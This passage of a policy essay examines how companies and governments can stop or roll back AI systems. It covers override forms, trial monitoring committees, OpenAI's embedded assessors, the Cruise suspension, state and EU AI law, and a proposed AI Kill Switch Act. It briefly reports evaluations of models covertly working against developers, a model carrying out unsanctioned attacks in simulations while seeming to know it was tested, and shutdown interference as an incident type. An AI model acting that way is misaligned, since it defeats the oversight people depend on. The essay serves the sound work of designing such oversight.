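People can also evade the stop by changing its settings. At the shop, an engineer could take a minute to raise the threshold from five wrong refunds to 50, so a second person should have to approve any change. It is safer still to make the agent's payment login expire at noon, the deadline for the clerk's check, unless she renews it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar scheme for AI chips, which would run only with a valid authorisation. The drawback of an expiring login is that the agent will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong, for example because the clerk forgot to renew it.

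### Publishing the criterion

A company that publishes its rule lets outsiders compare what it does with what it promised. The frontier labs have published their capability thresholds. Publishing a rule doesn't stop a company from changing it, as Anthropic did, or from wording it so loosely that nobody can prove a breach.

Publishing a commitment also does little unless somebody checks it. Before a trial starts, medical researchers publicly register the outcomes they plan to measure. The COMPare project at Oxford compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered plans and found only nine that had reported their outcomes correctly. In total, the trials' researchers had left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so.

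The shop has to keep its threshold secret from fraudsters, but it can give a dated copy to its accountant, who can later confirm that nobody has changed it. This takes almost no effort, but customers can't check for themselves that the threshold is unchanged.

### Written and signed overrides

If overriding a rule in a particular case requires a signature and a reason, the person who does it can't later claim the override was a misunderstanding.

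The British government uses this device for public spending. A department's top official who thinks a payment is poor value can ask the minister for a "ministerial direction", a written order to go ahead, which the department normally publishes. In 2015 the top official at the Cabinet Office objected to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Ministers ordered the payment in writing, and the charity closed that August. The procedure didn't prevent a bad decision, but it put on record that ministers were responsible for it.

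Signing overrides can become routine, as signing waivers did at NASA. Limiting the number of overrides and giving each an expiry date would prevent some of this. Filling in a form takes perhaps 20 minutes, a delay that matters little if the agent is already off but is serious if it is still paying fraudsters.

### Separating the person who stops from the person who sells

At US airlines, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share legal responsibility for the decision to fly. Both must sign the release, so either can refuse, and neither is responsible for selling tickets. At NASA, by contrast, the same manager imposed the launch constraint and waived it.

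People usually get around this device by applying pressure from above. If the customer-service manager reports to the product manager, or her bonus depends on how many refunds the agent handles, her independence is only formal. The head of the company should therefore set her pay. The main drawback is the time she needs to understand the agent well enough to judge it. The evidence for this device is limited, so it probably works best alongside a clear threshold.

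### Monitoring committees in clinical trials

Drug companies have an interest in how their trials turn out, so many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee, usually several doctors and a statistician. The committee knows which treatment is doing better while the trial is running, but the patients, their doctors and the company don't. It meets at planned intervals to compare the groups, often using stopping boundaries like Pocock's, and recommends that the company continue, change or stop the trial.

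The company makes the final decision. There is no good public count of how often companies follow the committees' advice, partly because the committees' discussions are confidential. People who serve on the committees generally say companies rarely reject it. This is plausible, because a company that carried on after a warning about deaths would have to explain itself to regulators, ethics boards and eventually courts.

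A monitoring committee can also report its concerns outside the company. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee told the company and a US government institute that the figures might be out of date. The institute made the concern public within a day, and two days later AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76%.

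Committees have much less power to keep a trial going than to stop it. In the CONVINCE trial of a blood-pressure drug, the sponsor ended the study two years early for commercial reasons. This matters less for AI agents, since an owner who wants to stop one should be able to.

A committee gets most of its influence from seeing the results before the company does. An AI company, however, sees its own test results first, so outside reviewers depend on what it shows them. The shop couldn't afford a full committee, but it could pay an outside bookkeeper for two hours a month to recheck a sample of refunds and write to the owner.

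### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
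| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Outside evaluators have some access inside OpenAI, but it is limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week visit from early December, with access to a few models and their raw reasoning. Transluce is taking no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

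In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), outside researchers said the program falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage an employee with doubts about a test from speaking up. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

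The assessors' main power is to publish. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed from a report, but it can't ask Apollo to remove them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These terms are still better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

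Transluce's published terms don't let it stop a training run or a release. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, and it can halt a model's release under commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the attorneys general secured commitments on exactly the kinds of decision that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that the nonprofit must answer for them. An assessor with a serious finding would therefore have to persuade a committee that can halt a release but isn't known to have done so in the cases described here.

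Timing is another weakness. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within about eleven weeks, so a four-month assessment can easily finish after the model it examined has gone on sale. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it delays the publicity meant to put pressure on the company.

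Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI could give the findings more weight by promising not to widen a model's release until it has answered each serious one in writing. The company would still make the decision, but it would find the assessors harder to ignore.

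### Contracts with customers and insurers

A contract lets somebody outside the company claim money if the company breaks its rule. Property insurers have long used such terms. For example, a fire policy may require the owner to keep the sprinklers working, and the insurer can refuse to pay if they were switched off.

Insurance can make an owner less willing to stop an agent unless the cover ends soon after a rollback trigger is met. Suppose a fraud costs a shop $4,000 a day at full scale, and a day without the agent costs it $2,000. If an insurer covers 80% of the fraud losses, the shop bears only $800 a day and saves money by leaving the agent on. If the cover ends 30 minutes after a trigger is met, the shop then bears the full $4,000 a day, so stopping the agent is cheaper.

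The shop could get around that condition by not looking for wrong refunds, so the policy should also require the daily check. Insurers will charge for verifying that the shop does the check, and a small shop may not find an insurer willing to write such a policy.

Customer contracts often discourage a company from stopping a faulty agent, because many business customers demand compensation when a service is down. Providing for safety stops in contracts, as O'Brien and colleagues advise, helps reduce this pressure. The contract could exempt the company from compensation for a stop that follows a written trigger, and double what it owes for harm that occurs after it has overridden a trigger.

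### Cruise and the California regulator

A regulator that controls a company's permit can force the company to stop. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, effective immediately. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, which the department learned about from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the video over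 a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

Cruise needed the DMV's permission to operate, so the DMV could stop it without suing or proving a crime. The suspension had no fixed length, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could apply to return. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country, including where the DMV had no authority. Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

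The case also shows two limits. It took 22 days to stop the cars, which could have hit somebody else in that time, and the DMV depended on the company for evidence. Cruise might have kept its permits longer if nobody else had told the DMV about the dragging, or kept them altogether if it had fully described the accident at the start.

### What the law requires now

AI companies don't need a permit to release a model in the United States, so regulators have no permit to suspend. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

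| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Must a company follow its own policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| Must it report incidents? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay. The code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
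| Must it be able to shut a model down? | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | No explicit duty for these models, but the European Commission can order a withdrawal |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws turn a published promise into a legal duty. But a $1 million fine is about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its second-quarter rate, so the fine alone won't deter a large lab. A finding that the lab broke its own safety policy might hurt it more.

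A company can still change its policy, but in California it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic could lawfully have dropped its promise to pause in this way, provided it followed the old policy until the change.

The duty may also encourage companies to promise less. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* to halt development at the Critical level, but it wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. There, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable and that it "may" consult outside experts, but it doesn't repeat the promise to halt development. If the law binds the company only to this second document, the stronger promise has less legal force. California separately forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk,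 which might also cover the *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI's legal framework contains part of a rollback criterion. When the company approves a model, it records why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. If it has reasonable grounds to think the judgement has been undermined for a model covered by the EU rules, it reassesses the risks and updates its report. The framework doesn't attach an action to these conditions, such as restricting the model within 24 hours. Under the EU code, companies commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if necessary when its risks become unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

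The reporting duties have gaps too. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's servers, the incident could fall outside both definitions.

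EU law requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system, such as some of those used in hiring or credit, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. This requirement doesn't apply until December 2027, and it probably wouldn't cover an agent that only handles refunds. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement for the largest models in 2024 (SB 1047), but the governor vetoed it.

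### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the House on 23 July 2026 meant to guarantee that the companies building the most powerful AI models can shut them down. No law guarantees this now, according to a supporter quoted by Lieu's office. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

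The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, including returning to an earlier version. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days.

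The department could then order a company to act, but only after determining that an incident had occurred, such as interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage, or a loss of control. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, about 27% of OpenAI's daily revenue in the second quarter. A company might pay that for a few days, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

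The bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. Its definition of an incident excludes structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The coverage rule leaves another gap because it applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means one particular model, the newest and most capable models would be exempt until the year after they earned that much. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions.

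A shutdown order would also affect businesses that had done nothing wrong, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. If the refund agent ran on the model being shut down, the shop might get little warning. Its response plan should treat a government order like any other sudden loss of its supplier.

Another bill could weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. On 19 November one of its sponsors published a summary under which state laws more protective than the federal rules would remain in force, but the bill's text had not yet changed, Broadband Breakfast reports.

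### Should a company decide alone?

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) says OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra looks right, but objects that the company was the one making it. Labs earn more by having the best model on the market, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a competitor might not. Jackson therefore wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. The case is stronger because most of the people a dangerous model would harm have no say in what a lab does.

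One objection to outside control is that it can be too slow. Regulators took 22 days to suspend Cruise, while an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. This is a good reason to leave the emergency switch with the company, but a weaker objection to reviews before release, when customers don't yet have the model and a few weeks' delay mostly costs the lab revenue. Delay can still do harm if the model would have helped defenders find flaws before attackers did.

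Another is expertise, since the labs know their models best and pay far more than governments do. But the UK government's AI Security Institute has tested GPT-6 Astra. Jackson reports that the institute found the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, though it often seemed to know that it was in a simulation. Governments can evidently hire people who understand these systems. They still need access from the companies, which a law could require.

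The most serious objection is that an official could switch off a model because its answers embarrass the government, or might, rather than because it is dangerous. The Kill Switch Act has some protection against this. The response must be proportionate, the department must report each order to Congress, and the company can go to a federal appeals court. But the order stays in force while the company asks the department to reconsider. The company has 48 hours to ask and the department has five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. This can take up to a week, and a week without revenue would cost OpenAI roughly $520 million. The bill also defines loss of control broadly enough to include a model pursuing almost any goal its developer didn't intend.

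A regulator therefore needs a precise criterion as much as the shop does. A law could limit emergency orders to a short list of measurable events and cancel any order that a judge hasn't confirmed within three days. With those limits, it seems worth giving a government the power to stop a model when its owner refuses. The risk of misuse could otherwise outweigh the benefit, particularly while serious incidents remain rare.

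### An override form for the refund agent

The shop is too small for most of these devices, but it can afford a form. The manager still switches the agent off first, and the form is then the only way to restart it before it has met the restart conditions. Here is a completed example from the first release:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which criterion stopped the agent? | Five wrong refunds in one day, version signed on 4 January |
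| What happened? | The clerk found the fifth at 3:40 p.m., and the agent was off at 4:02 |
| Which restart condition has the agent not met? | The engineers haven't fixed the cause |
| Why restart it now? | All five refunds went to one customer, whom we have blocked |
| What is the best reason not to? | Other customers may know the same wording |
| What limits apply? | 50 requests a day and no refund above $50 |
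| What is the most we could lose? | $2,500 a day |
| When does this override end? | In 24 hours, when the agent stops automatically |
| How many overrides in the past 90 days? | None |
| Who agrees? | Signed by the customer-service manager and the head of accounts |

The product manager can argue for the override but can't sign it. The override form isn't valid if the field for the best reason not to restart is blank. The clerk and the shop's owner get a copy of the form the same day, and the outside bookkeeper reads all the forms at the next monthly check. One more wrong refund ends the override early. The shop allows two overrides in any 90 days, and after that the agent stays off until it meets every restart condition.
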